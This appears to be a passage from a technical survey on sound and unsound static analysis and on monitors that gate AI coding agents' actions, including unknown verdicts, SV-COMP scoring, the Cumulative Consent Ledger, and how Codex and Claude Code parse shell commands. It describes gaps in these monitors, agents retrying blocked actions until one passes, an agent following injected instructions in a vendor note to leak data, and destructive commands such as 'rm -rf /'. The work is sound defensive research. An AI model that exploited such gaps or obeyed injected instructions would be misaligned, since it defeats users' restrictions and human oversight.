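On average, the tools could build a graph for only 58% of the apps within the hour. Samhi and colleagues compared the tools on the 126 apps that all of them could handle, which were probably among the simplest. The tools missed an average of 61% of the methods that executed. The random inputs exercised only 8% of the average app's methods, so the number of missed methods is a lower bound, but more thorough testing could raise or lower the percentage.

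The main cause is that Android itself starts much of an app's code. For example, when an app calls `execute()` on a background task, Android then runs the task's `doInBackground` method, which no line of the app calls. An analyzer without a rule for this mechanism will not connect the two. Methods that start this way made up about 20% of the missed methods, and the rest were reached through them.

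More precise algorithms missed more of the methods that executed. The tool FlowDroid missed an average of 1,294 per app with its coarsest algorithm, which lets a call reach any method that the declared types allow, and 1,965 with its most precise one. A more precise algorithm should remove only calls that cannot happen, but these algorithms also removed calls that did happen. Attempts to fill the gaps had little effect. EdgeMiner, an earlier project, listed 19,510 methods that Android might call, but the list included only 379 of the more than one million methods that executed in the full set of apps.

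Samhi and colleagues counted missing methods rather than missed bugs, so their results do not contradict those for Clousot. Developers of five of the tools replied to the researchers' inquiries. None was surprised, and they said they were not aiming for a sound and complete call graph.

### Choosing where to be unsound

Many bug finders apply the same shortcuts everywhere, such as analyzing only one pass through each loop and ignoring every call to an unknown library function. In *Machine-Learning-Guided Selectively Unsound Static Analysis*, Heo, Oh and Yi (2017) instead trained an analyzer to choose where to take these shortcuts.

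The example program has two loops. The first steps through the fixed string "hello world" and never goes past the end, but an analyzer that tracks only the range of each number cannot prove this, so it raises a false alarm. The second loop counts up to a number that the user supplies, and the program then reads the string at that position, which may be past the end. Analyzing both loops soundly finds this bug but also raises the false alarm. Taking the unsound shortcut on both avoids the false alarm but misses the bug, so the best choice is to take it on the first loop only.

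To train the analyzer to make such choices, the researchers used programs whose bugs they already knew. They applied the shortcut to one loop or library call at a time and labeled that loop or call harmless if the analyzer still found as many real bugs and raised fewer false alarms. They then trained a classifier on only the harmless examples, using 37 features, such as whether a loop's condition depends on outside input. They left out the other examples on the theory that harmless code looks alike while bugs are unusual in many ways. In a new program, the analyzer takes the shortcut on code that resembles the harmless examples and analyzes other loops and library calls soundly.

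Heo and colleagues tested this on buffer overflows, in which a program accesses memory beyond the end of a block, and format-string bugs, which let untrusted input control how a program formats text. In each test, they trained the classifier on all the programs except the one being analyzed.

| Treatment of loops and library calls | Buffer overflows found (of 138) | False alarms | Format-string bugs found (of 106) | False alarms |
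|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound everywhere | 118 | 677 | 106 | 273 |
| Selectively unsound | 100 | 264 | 92 | 28 |
| Unsound everywhere | 33 | 104 | 16 | 5 |

For format-string bugs, the experiment varied only library calls. "Sound" here refers only to the loops and calls in the experiment, because the underlying analyzer ignores some other operations. This may explain why even the first version missed 20 buffer overflows.

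The selective version found most of the bugs with far fewer false alarms. Its success depended partly on which shortcuts it took, not only on how many. In a separate comparison on buffer overflows, the trained analyzer found 96 bugs with 266 false alarms, while one that chose shortcuts at random, at the same rate, found 79 on average with about 267. The bugs the trained analyzer missed were mainly in loops that looked like harmless ones.

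### Why Coverity preferred misses

Coverity's experience helps explain why developers of bug finders are willing to miss bugs. The company's founders turned a research tool into a commercial product in 2002, and by the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block, Chelf and colleagues, 2010) reports that the tool skipped code, sometimes whole files, that caused too many false alarms or was too complex to analyze.

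In Coverity's experience, users started ignoring a tool when more than 30% of its reports were false, and they overlooked real bugs among the false ones. Coverity aimed for less than 20% and, when it had to choose, usually preferred fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. Early reports mattered most, since users might give up on the tool if the first three or so were wrong. Users also tended to dismiss complicated bugs as false when they did not understand the reports, which lowered their trust further. For many years Coverity therefore left out checks for concurrency errors, which were fairly easy to find but hard to explain.

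Missed bugs hurt the business much less, because customers rarely noticed them. Because of a fault, an early research version of the tool ignored most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Finding more bugs could even upset customers. At one company, the tool reported about 2,400 errors and the staff fixed about 1,200. An upgrade then reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the new version had apparently undone the staff's work, and that the old one had missed so many errors. Some companies that used the tool to decide whether software was ready for release refused to upgrade just before a release, when finding more bugs would have been most useful.

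Bessey and colleagues acknowledge the problem of drawing lessons from a single company. Their account is also mainly evidence about what customers will tolerate, and a missed bug can do serious harm even if no customer notices it.

### From bug finder to gate

The case for unsound bug finders depends partly on how people use them, which differs from using a monitor as a gate and running every action it passes.

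When a bug finder misses a bug, the programmer is usually no worse off than without the tool. When a gate misses a harmful command, the command runs. The miss makes no difference if the agent would have run the command anyway, but it causes the harm if the gate replaced a person who would have refused the command. This can happen in Metere's design, where a pass replaces human approval of irreversible calls.

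A mistake that might make an analyzer miss a few bugs can do much more damage if the analyzer also runs commands. An early version of Coverity's tool found the code to check by reading the output of a customer's build process and running the build commands again. At one company, the tool misread a directory path as an empty string and used it in a command to change directory, which moved it to the top level of the file system. The build then ran `rm -rf *` with full administrative rights to clear temporary files, and deleted every file on the system.

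Other checks can also catch bugs that a bug finder misses. The blog post *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* discusses a study at Google in which very few of the bugs that a static analyzer found were serious or had caused problems in production. The researchers credited Google's other checks on code, including human review, tests, and trial releases to a small share of machines or users. A gate decides immediately before the action runs. If the action is irreversible, no later check can prevent the harm, although backups or limits on what the agent can reach may reduce it.

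Another premise is that programmers are not trying to evade the analyzer, which is false of malware writers. The Android malware Scylla uses one of the system's scheduling services to start its harmful code, and Samhi and colleagues found that only 4 of the 13 tools could trace a path to the point where that code starts. An agent can also exploit a monitor's gaps deliberately, but the premise can fail without that intent. An agent whose action is blocked may try other ways to do the same task until one gets past the monitor.

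Even without retries, a monitor's record on human code may be a poor guide to its performance on an agent's code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by AI models and by people. Static analysis flagged 33% to 46% of the AI programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human ones. When the programs ran, however, 9.3% of the AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones had violations such as memory errors. A gate that relied on the static results would therefore have let through the code with more violations. Differences in problem difficulty, code length and testing depth did not fully explain the gap.

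Coverity's argument about false alarms applies to only some gates. Its 30% limit applies to the share of *reports* that are false. For a gate that blocks actions automatically, a more useful measure is the share of *harmless actions* it blocks, and the two can differ greatly when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A gate blocks 9 of the harmful ones and 0.25% of the others, the rate at which benign calls failed in Joos and Pradel's test. It raises about 25 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false, but 99.75% of harmless actions still run. This may be acceptable if the agent can find another way to do its task. If a person has to review every alarm, Coverity's experience suggests that they may stop taking alarms seriously.

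For a fixed set of attempted actions, an imperfect gate is usually better than none, because blocking some harmful actions does less damage than letting all of them run, unless blocking harmless ones also does serious damage. In Joos and Pradel's test, the monitor cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of about nine. But people may give an agent more freedom because it has a gate. If the agent then faced more than about nine times as many similar attacks, more would succeed than without the gate. And if the gate replaces a reviewer who would have stopped 95% of harmful actions, it must miss fewer than 5% to be an improvement.

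How much soundness matters for a gate depends on what the gate controls. Xie and colleagues predicted in 2005 that unsound tools would come first in almost every field, but that users would accept the drawbacks of soundness where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. By that reasoning, soundness matters more for a gate on irreversible deletions than for one on commands that only list files.

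A monitor with known gaps can also report which of them might affect each action, which is more useful to a gate than a general list in the documentation. Christakis and colleagues note that a simple check of a program's text can show whether it might be affected by most of the kinds of unsoundness they did not instrument. Similarly, a monitor that skips unread scripts can detect from the command in (c) that it is about to skip one, so it need not report (c) as safe.

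## "Unknown" as a separate verdict

When a monitor detects that it is about to skip a script, as in (c), it can return an *unknown verdict* instead of passing the script or raising an alarm. An unknown verdict is an explicit report that the analysis established neither safety nor a violation. The gate still needs a separate rule for handling unknowns, such as blocking them by default, escalating them or letting them run under restrictions.

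### What an unknown verdict reports

For a single action, let *A* be the set of effects that the analyzer cannot rule out, and let *S* be the set of effects that the policy permits. If the analyzer is sound, the action's real effect is somewhere in *A*. There are three possibilities:

- Every effect in *A* is in *S*, so the action is safe.
- No effect in *A* is in *S*, so the action violates the policy.
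- *A* contains both permitted and forbidden effects, so the verdict is unknown.

A verifier with only two verdicts raises the same alarm for a mixed set as for a certain violation. A bug finder that reports only certain violations reports nothing for either a mixed set or a safe action.

An unknown verdict differs from the abstract value ⊤, because ⊤ describes values or effects, while the verdict concerns whether an action complies with a policy. In (b), `rm -r "$OUT"`, the analyzer gives `OUT` the value ⊤. The verdict is unknown for the policy "delete only inside the project" but safe for the policy "send nothing over the network". A verdict can also be unknown without ⊤. If `OUT` is either `build` or `/home`, the description is precise, but the first policy permits deleting only `build`.

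An unknown verdict also differs from a low confidence score. A classifier that sees only the command `./clean.sh` might estimate a 97% chance that it is harmless, because most scripts with that name are. That estimate may be good, but it would be the same if someone had replaced the script's contents an hour earlier. A score of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. An unknown verdict includes no estimate of the likelihood of harm, and many actions that receive it are almost certainly harmless.

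Some monitors also use a "warn" label, which specifies how the gate or the user should respond. It can cover both a minor violation that the monitor has established and a script that it could not read. A reviewer has to treat these differently, because the minor violation needs no further investigation, while reading the script may show whether there is a violation at all.

### Combining verdicts

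An agent usually takes many actions, so a monitor needs a way to combine its verdicts on them. The standard rules come from a three-valued logic that Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938 for statements whose truth an algorithm may never determine.

| *X* | *Y* | *X* and *Y* | *X* or *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
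| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

The order of *X* and *Y* makes no difference. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. In each row, the result is definite only if it would be the same whether each unknown turned out to be true or false.

If a sequence is harmful whenever at least one of its actions is, the rule for "or" applies, with *X* as "the first action is harmful" and *Y* as "the second action is harmful". If the agent plans to run (a), which is harmless, and then (c), which is unknown, the plan is unknown. If it plans to run (c) and then `rm -r /home`, the plan is harmful whatever `clean.sh` does. A gate can therefore reject a plan with unknown actions if it knows that another action is harmful, but it has to resolve every unknown before it can certify a plan as harmless.

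Unknowns accumulate quickly under this rule. If each of an agent's actions has an independent 1% chance of being unknown, about 63% of sessions with 100 actions will contain at least one unknown (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and the monitor cannot certify those sessions as a whole.

Kleene's tables use only the separate verdicts, so they can lose information about how the verdicts are related. Consider this script, under a policy that permits deletions only inside `build/`:

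```
if [ "$1" = old ]; then
  rm -r src
else
  rm -r docs
fi
```

Without the value of `$1`, "the script deletes `src`" and "the script deletes `docs`" are both unknown, so the table gives unknown for "the script deletes `src` or `docs`". But if both directories exist, one of the deletions must happen, and the policy forbids both. An analyzer that keeps the whole set of possible effects finds that none is permitted and can report a violation.

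The rule also assumes that each verdict still holds when its action runs. If `clean.sh` runs before (a), it may move the user's source code into `build`, and (a) would then delete that code. The monitor has to judge (a) again after the script has run, or treat (a) as unknown too. Combining separate verdicts with "or" also misses cases where two actions are harmless separately but harmful together, such as copying a password into a file and publishing the file.

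### Unknown answers from logic solvers

Many analyzers use a logic solver for part of their work. The simplest kind, a *SAT solver*, takes a formula whose variables are each true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* allows a solver to answer "satisfiable" if it has found such values and "unsatisfiable" if it has a proof that none exist. Otherwise, it must answer "unknown". Some tracks also require the solver to print the values or write out the proof.

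A formula with *n* variables has only 2ⁿ combinations of values, so a SAT solver could always find the answer with enough time. Solvers such as Z3, which Metere's worked example uses, also accept formulas about integers, text and other data. Some of these questions are undecidable, so extra time cannot remove every "unknown" verdict.

A solver can return a definite answer even when the monitor's verdict should be "unknown". For (b), a monitor could use a solver to check whether any value of `OUT` would make the command delete something outside the project. The solver would return "satisfiable" and a value such as `/home`. This shows only that harm is possible, because the formula omits the value `OUT` already has in the agent's shell. If the monitor then checks whether any value would make the command comply, the solver would again return "satisfiable", this time with `build`. Together, these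 results show that the verdict on (b) is unknown.

The verdict can also be unknown because the solver ran out of time. The remedy then might be a longer time limit or a simpler formula, whereas (b) needs only the value of `OUT`. An unknown verdict is therefore more useful if it comes with a reason.

### Inconclusive verdicts on a run in progress

*Runtime verification* checks a running system against a rule. Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events in runs that continue forever. A monitor sees only the beginning of a run, so *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives it three verdicts: *false* if no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, *true* if every continuation satisfies it, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

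One of their examples is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its setup function. The equivalent for an agent might be "delete nothing until a backup has finished". The verdict is false if the agent deletes a file first and true if the backup finishes first, and no later action can change either verdict. Until one of those two events happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

For some rules, a monitor can never reach a conclusive verdict. No finite observation can settle whether every request will eventually be granted, since a waiting request may still be granted and a new request may always follow. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* divides the inconclusive verdict into two, *possibly false* while a request is waiting and *possibly true* when the system has granted every request so far.

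A monitor with only two verdicts has to give a definite one too early. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares a four-valued monitor with MonPoly, an existing two-valued one, on simulated medical evacuations. The four-valued monitor flagged six points, and MonPoly flagged five of them and no others. At one of those five, MonPoly reported a definite violation, but the four-valued verdict was only "possibly false".

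An inconclusive verdict differs from an unknown verdict on an action. The verdict on the rule "never delete anything outside the project" stays inconclusive for as long as an agent obeys it, because a later action could still break it. A gate that blocked actions whenever the verdict was inconclusive would block the first one. The gate instead needs to determine whether the next action would make the verdict false, which it cannot do for (c) even with a complete record of the run so far.

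Other work allows for events that the monitor cannot see. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor that returns true or false only when its observations establish the verdict, and "?" otherwise. The "?" can mean that the verdict still depends on future events or that the monitor missed an earlier event.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) separates these cases by adding a value for rules whose truth is undefined from the monitor's point of view. One of the six resulting verdicts is "unknown, but it will never be violated from the monitor's point of view". A gate should not treat that verdict as a pass, because the rule may still become undefined, and a violation could then occur where the monitor cannot see it.

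### Marking where an analysis is sound

An analyzer can also attach "unknown" to parts of a program. *Defensive Points-To Analysis* (Smaragdakis and Kastrinis, 2018) describes in full the "defensive" Java analysis that Smaragdakis's talk summarizes. The analysis calculates which objects each variable may refer to, even in programs that contain *opaque code*, meaning code the analyzer cannot examine.

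In one collection of 461 Java programs, roughly 80% use reflection, so a soundness theorem that excludes reflection guarantees nothing about them. Smaragdakis and Kastrinis instead have the analysis produce two results for a program *P*: the set of objects possible at each place in the program, and a set Claim(*P*) of the places where those sets are complete. Their theorem is that on every run, any object that occurs at a place in Claim(*P*) belongs to the set calculated for that place. This theorem applies to nearly all programs but may cover only a small part of each.

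Every set starts empty, which here means "I don't know". The analysis adds objects to a set only after establishing that no unexamined source could add others. For example:

```
y.fld = new A();
x = y.fld;
```

The first line creates an object and stores it in a field of `y`, and the second copies the field to `x`. If nothing can change the field between these lines, the set for `x` contains only the new object. If the program calls an unknown method between them that might change the field, the set for `x` stays empty.

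On large Java programs, the defensive analysis gave complete sets for 34% to 74% as many local variables as a conventional unsound analysis covered. The unsound analysis covers more of the program, but only the defensive analysis shows which of its results are reliable, so another tool can use those results without checking them again.

Smaragdakis and Kastrinis treat "unknown" and ⊤ alike because, for their purposes, failing to find all of a variable's possible values is as bad as finding that it can hold anything. Treating them alike is right if the only decision is whether to certify the code, but the difference matters for a monitor that can look for more information. If `OUT` comes from the environment, further analysis of the script cannot limit its value, and the monitor has to inspect the environment. If the script calculates `OUT` through many fixed steps, a longer analysis may be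 enough.

### Recording assumptions

A monitor can report the assumption under which an action would be safe instead of returning "unknown". Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz similarly added Clousot's unsound assumptions to programs as explicit checks. In their example with two arrays, Clousot proves an assertion by assuming that the arrays are different. Once the assumption is written down, the result becomes "the assertion holds if `a` and `b` are different arrays", which is true. A runtime check can then test the condition.

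For (b), the corresponding verdict is "safe if `OUT` names an ordinary directory inside the project". The gate could look up `OUT` in the agent's shell just before the command runs, when the value is available, and inspect the directory. With little extra work, this would replace an unknown verdict with a definite one, as long as nothing changes between the check and the deletion.

A recorded assumption can still be false, as some of Clousot's were when the tests ran. A gate that receives a conditional verdict and doesn't check the condition is therefore no safer than one that receives an unsound pass.

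The method also helps only when the condition is easier to check than the original question. For (c), an assumption strong enough to show that the script is safe would be "`clean.sh` deletes nothing outside `build/`", which is what the monitor could not determine in the first place.

### When answering pays: the scoring of SV-COMP

Whether developers build tools that return "unknown" depends partly on how others score those tools. SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify software, has an explicit scoring system. Each task asks whether a program satisfies a given property. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the points, which have been basically the same since 2021:

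| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True": the program satisfies the property | +2 | −32 |
| "False": the program violates the property | +1 | −16 |

An answer of "unknown" scores 0 in SV-COMP. The competition's *Call for Participation* counts crashes, timeouts and running out of memory as "unknown", and explains that one right answer should not make up for a wrong one. A tool that answered by tossing a coin would lose an average of 11.25 points per task if half the programs were correct.

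Let *p* be the probability that the program satisfies the property. The expected score for answering "true" is

2*p* − 32(1 − *p*) = 34*p* − 32,

which is positive only if *p* is above 32/34, or about 94%. The expected score for "false" is

(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 1 − 17*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 1/17, or about 6%. Between these limits, the best answer is "unknown".

The threshold is often higher in practice, because in many categories a right answer earns points only if the tool also supplies a *witness*, a file of evidence, and a separate program confirms it. If a right "true" will be confirmed with probability *c*, answering "true" raises the expected score only when *p* is above 16/(16 + *c*). In the largest category of the 2026 competition, about a quarter of the right answers from the second-placed tool, ESBMC-kind, went unconfirmed. With *c* = 0.75, the threshold is about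 95.5%.

Under this scoring, the leading tools leave many tasks unanswered and make few mistakes. The overall winner for C programs, UAutomizer, earned points on 16,550 of 36,402 tasks and gave 10 wrong answers. Tools built for other purposes can score very badly. The organizers ran Infer, a bug finder, without active support from its developers, and it scored −131,447 in one category.

These thresholds do not carry over directly to a gate. In SV-COMP an unknown costs nothing, but a gate that receives one may have to interrupt the agent or a reviewer. Suppose that correctly passing a harmless action gains *g*, passing a harmful one loses *L*, and handling an unknown costs *k*. Passing the action is then better than treating it as unknown if

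*p* > (*L* − *k*)/(*L* + *g*),

where *p* is the probability that the action is harmless. With SV-COMP's values of 2 and 32, raising *k* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 94% to 91%. If a wrong deletion is 10,000 times as bad as a right one is good, and *k* is negligible, the threshold is 99.99%. A monitor for irreversible actions therefore needs far stronger evidence than SV-COMP requires.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

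*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an agent monitor with a separate unknown verdict. It detects harm that arises from a combination of actions. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and puts the individual invoice entries in a file named `report.csv`. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

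The monitor keeps that history as a graph of which files came from which others. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor counts everything the agent used to produce it, and all of their ancestors, as the file's ancestors. This is an over-approximation, because the new file may contain nothing from some of them. For a proposed action *a*, the monitor works out the combined effect of *a* and the earlier steps, then applies these tests in order:

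1. If the graph is incomplete for *a*, the verdict is *U* (unknown).
2. If the effect violates the user's policy, the verdict is *B* (violation).
3. Otherwise, the verdict is *A* (allowed).

Hossain and colleagues present this as the intended behavior but give no formal guarantee for tools or side effects that the monitor does not observe. They also use the same records in an approval screen for human reviewers, which they tested separately.

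To test the monitor as a gate, they ran two agents based on small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 24 pairs of malicious and benign tasks. They tested each agent with the gate off, so that every action went ahead, and with the gate blocking both violations and unknowns. For each agent and gate setting, they ran every task five times, giving 120 malicious and 120 benign runs.

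| Agent | Gate | Malicious runs with unsafe effects (of 120) | Benign runs completed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama | on | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen | off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen | on | 7 | 106 |

The gate prevented nearly nine in ten of the unsafe effects, but each agent completed four fewer benign tasks with it. The gate treated violations and unknowns alike, so these results do not show whether separating them would help.

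A further experiment gives indirect evidence that it did. The Llama agent's full monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected 48 when the researchers removed the links between files, and 51 when they instead withheld part of the record of events. Detection fell by similar amounts, but unsafe effects occurred in 18 of 120 runs without the links and in only 8 with the partial record. A likely explanation is that the monitor detected many of the gaps in the record and returned "unknown", so the gate blocked those actions, but it had no sign that the links were missing.

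With the partial record, blocking unknowns also reduced benign completion to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the Llama agent when the record was complete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a reviewer, with a statement of what evidence is missing, instead of silently blocking them.

### Counting unknowns

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor on 120 proposed actions that violated a policy. It raised 107 alerts, missed 7 violations and returned "unknown" for 6. Its *recall*, the share of violations it caught, depends on how one counts the six unknowns:

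| Treatment of unknowns | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 107/120 | 89.2% |
| Leave them out | 107/114 | 93.9% |
| Count them as caught | 113/120 | 94.2% |

Hossain and colleagues report 89.2%, which is the right figure for how often the monitor identified a violation and for the share of violations a gate would stop if it let unknowns run. A gate that blocks unknowns would stop 94.2%. Excluding unknowns from the calculation would measure neither rate, and it would let a monitor score higher by returning "unknown" on every difficult case.

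Whether a gate blocks unknowns also affects how many harmless actions it stops. On 120 harmless actions, the monitor raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. A gate that blocks only alerts would stop 4.2% of them, and one that also blocks unknowns would stop 5.8%. The 94.2% recall counts unknowns as blocked, so the matching rate for harmless actions is 5.8%, not 4.2%.

Six of the eight unknowns in this test were violations, but this does not show that unknown actions are usually harmful, because half of the actions in the test were violations by design. If only 100 of 10,000 actions were violations and the monitor returned "unknown" at the same rates, it would do so for about 5 violations and 165 harmless actions, so only about 3% of the unknowns would be violations. This estimate is rough because it is based on just eight unknowns.

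### Missing evidence and certain violations

The Ledger's definition tests for missing evidence before it tests for a violation, so its verdict can differ from that of Kleene's rule. Suppose an agent asks to send a file to a recipient the user has prohibited, and the record of how the agent made the file has a gap. "The recipient is prohibited" is true, and "the file contains prohibited data" is unknown. An action is a violation if either statement is true, so Kleene's rule gives "violation". The Ledger's definition gives "unknown" if the gap makes the graph incomplete for this action.

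The difference has no effect on a gate that blocks both verdicts. It matters if unknowns go to a reviewer, as Hossain and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who sees only a request to fill in the file's history might do so and approve the action, even though the monitor already had enough evidence to establish a violation.

One reason to check for missing evidence first is that a gap in the record can make a permitted action look like a violation. Suppose a policy forbids sending a file unless the user has approved it, and the record shows no approval. If the record has a gap, the approval may be in the missing part. Kleene's rule also gives "unknown" here, provided the monitor has not already marked the missing approval as false. A prohibited recipient is different, because nothing in the file's history could make the recipient acceptable. If any of the six unknowns among the violating actions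 were of this kind, testing for certain violations first would have turned them into alerts without new evidence.

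## Shell commands that coding agents' monitors do not interpret

Coding agents do much of their work by writing shell commands. Their monitors have to judge those commands from the text, which often does not determine what the commands will do. Several companies have published which commands their monitors interpret and what happens to the rest.

### From text to effects

Before a shell such as Bash runs a command, it rewrites parts of the text, which is called *expansion*. Lazarek and colleagues list seven kinds. For example, the shell replaces `$OUT` with the variable's value, `*.t` with the names of matching files, and `$(uname)` with whatever the program `uname` prints. Because of the last of these, *command substitution*, the shell may have to run one program to find out what the next command is. *Analyzing Shell Scripts*, a 2026 POPL tutorial, describes how a script alternates between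 expansion and execution until it ends.

Expansion also determines how many arguments a program receives. If `X` holds `my path/`, then `rm -r $X` tries to delete two things, `my` and `path/`. Double quotes around `$X` would prevent the split. Apple's iTunes updater, which wiped users' drives in 2001, contained code resembling `rm $1/usr`. If `$1` ends with a space, `rm` receives the system directory `/usr` as a separate argument.

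After expansion, the shell starts a program, and the command's text contains only that program's name and arguments. The program may be a script, like (c), or a binary compiled from any language. Lazarek and colleagues (2025) identify three obstacles to analysis: the shell's dynamic features, its dependence on the surrounding system, and the opaque programs it runs.

Their paper also shows how little a script's appearance reveals about its behavior, by comparing two repairs of the Steam updater that differ by one character. Both check whether the path to delete is the root of the file system. The correct repair deletes only if it is not (`!=`), while the faulty one deletes only if it is (`=`), so the only thing it can delete is the entire file system. The pattern matcher ShellCheck does not identify the first repair as safe or the second as certainly wrong.

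### How researchers model unknown commands

A deeper analysis needs a description of what each command does. SaSh, the analyzer that found the Steam bug, uses handwritten specifications. Each lists the conditions a command needs and its effects if it succeeds or fails. In the specification for `rm -r`, success means that the path is gone and failure means that nothing changed. But `rm a b c` can delete any subset of the three files, so it has eight possible outcomes. SaSh ignores the partial deletions because the number of combined outcomes would multiply with every command.

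This optimism is one reason SaSh works on long scripts. With a 60-second limit, a version without the optimistic assumptions and other optimizations found 18 fewer of the documented bugs than the full system. Lazarek and colleagues also used SaSh to find 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, whose maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

SaSh also optimistically assumes that a command without a specification has no effect. It follows `eval` only when it can determine the whole text to be run. Given only the command in (c), it would therefore find no deletion to warn about. A gate that ran every command SaSh did not warn about would run (c) unexamined.

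To cover more commands, the 2025 paper proposes having a language model translate a command's manual into a formal description of its valid options. A program would then run many variants of the command in test environments and record what they did. Li, Lazarek and colleagues develop another part of the proposal in *RT*, a type system that checks the text flowing between commands before they run. Where such analysis is inconclusive, Lazarek and colleagues would have a runtime monitor stop the script just before a dangerous action.

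The permission systems that coding agents document are much simpler. They divide a command into parts and compare the parts with rules.

### Codex and the analyzable subset

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can reach. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how users control which commands may run outside the sandbox. A rule has a prefix, such as `git add`, and a decision: `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. Codex compares the prefix with the list of words that make up the command.

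Agents often pass several commands to Bash as one string, using `bash -lc`. Codex splits the string into separate commands only if it consists of commands made of plain words and joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. A script falls outside this *analyzable subset* of the shell if it contains variables, wildcards, file redirection, substitutions, or control flow such as `if` and `for`. Shell expansion doesn't change the words of commands inside the subset, so the programs receive the same words that Codex reads.

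After splitting a string, Codex applies the rules to each part and takes the strictest decision. It checks every part even though `&&` and `||` may cause the shell to skip some, so it over-approximates the set of commands that will run. Taking the strictest decision is Kleene's rule for "or" if `forbidden` stands for harmful, `prompt` for unknown and `allow` for harmless.

Codex treats a script outside the subset as one invocation, consisting of `bash`, `-lc` and the full text, and applies the rules to that without trying to interpret the script. The variable in (b), `rm -r "$OUT"`, needs a shell to expand it, so Codex treats (b) as a `bash` command, and rules about `rm` do not apply. OpenAI describes this behavior as conservative, which is right for rules that allow commands, since permission to run `rm` does not extend to an `rm` with an unknown target. But a rule that forbids `rm` does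 not apply either, so what happens to (b) depends on how Codex handles commands that match no rule.

OpenAI's page states no general default for them, but one of its examples narrows the possibilities. A user has allowed `git add`, and the agent submits `git add . && rm -rf /`. The `rm` part prevents Codex from allowing the string automatically, although the example includes no rule against `rm`. The absence of a rule is therefore not permission to leave the sandbox. (A rule whose author omits the decision does default to `allow`, but only for commands that match it.)

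Codex's other controls then apply to an unmatched command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) lists these as approval modes and the sandbox. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the `sandbox_mode` setting determines what a command can touch, and `approval_policy` determines when Codex must ask for approval. Depending on these settings, (b) may run inside the sandbox or wait for a person to approve it.

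The script in (c), by contrast, is within the subset, because `./clean.sh` is a single plain word. Codex can match it exactly against a rule without any information about what the script does. The subset therefore contains commands whose *arguments* are known, even if their *effects* are not. Codex classifies (b) as opaque because of one variable and (c) as readable, although the monitor has more information about the effects of (b).

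Users can run `codex execpolicy check` on a command to see which rules match it. OpenAI does not describe any notice in the approval prompt that Codex has not split a script into separate commands. Such a notice would matter when a user turns an approval into a lasting rule, because a rule that allowed the prefix `bash -lc` would allow every script that Codex does not interpret.

### Claude Code's checks

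Claude Code also has rules that allow, ask or deny, but they match patterns in the command's text. For example, `Bash(rm *)` matches commands that begin with `rm`. Anthropic sets a higher standard for allowing a command than for stopping one. A command made of several parts runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, even one inside a loop or a substitution. Similarly, when a path is a link, an allow rule for files must match both the link and the file it leads to, while a deny rule needs to match only one.

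When a shell command is too complex for Claude Code to parse completely, Claude Code does not treat the command as read-only and instead prompts the user before running it. It always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters, which exceed its analysis limit. These defaults apply in Manual mode, where a person answers the prompts.

Claude Code accounts for some effects of shell expansion. It runs `ls *.ts` without prompting the user, because no option of `ls` can change anything. It prompts the user about `find` with an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard could expand to an option such as `-delete`. It also prompts the user when a command changes directory and then runs the version-control program `git`, even if each step is harmless alone, because `git` may run scripts stored in the new directory.

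According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code also checks deletions. It treats `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` as a deletion from the top of the file system, because `DIR` might be empty. The command has the same form as the one in the Steam bug. No allow rule can approve it. Manual mode asks the user, `dontAsk` mode denies the command, and auto mode sends it to a classifier. Claude Code handles the same uncertainty differently in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, where it denies the equivalent deletion in every mode without asking.

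The current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds a flag, "Dangerous rm operation not ruled out", that is close to an explicit unknown verdict. It separates commands that the monitor could not clear from deletions it has recognized as critical. No allow rule can approve a recognized critical deletion, but an allow rule can approve a flagged command unless it is a blanket rule that allows all Bash commands. Anthropic also warns that the check for critical deletions can miss some commands.

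In other cases, the user learns less. Anthropic's sample prompt shows the command, a description and "This command requires approval", but no reason. Claude Code offers to remember an approval only if the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, so if that option is missing, the command may have been hard to interpret.

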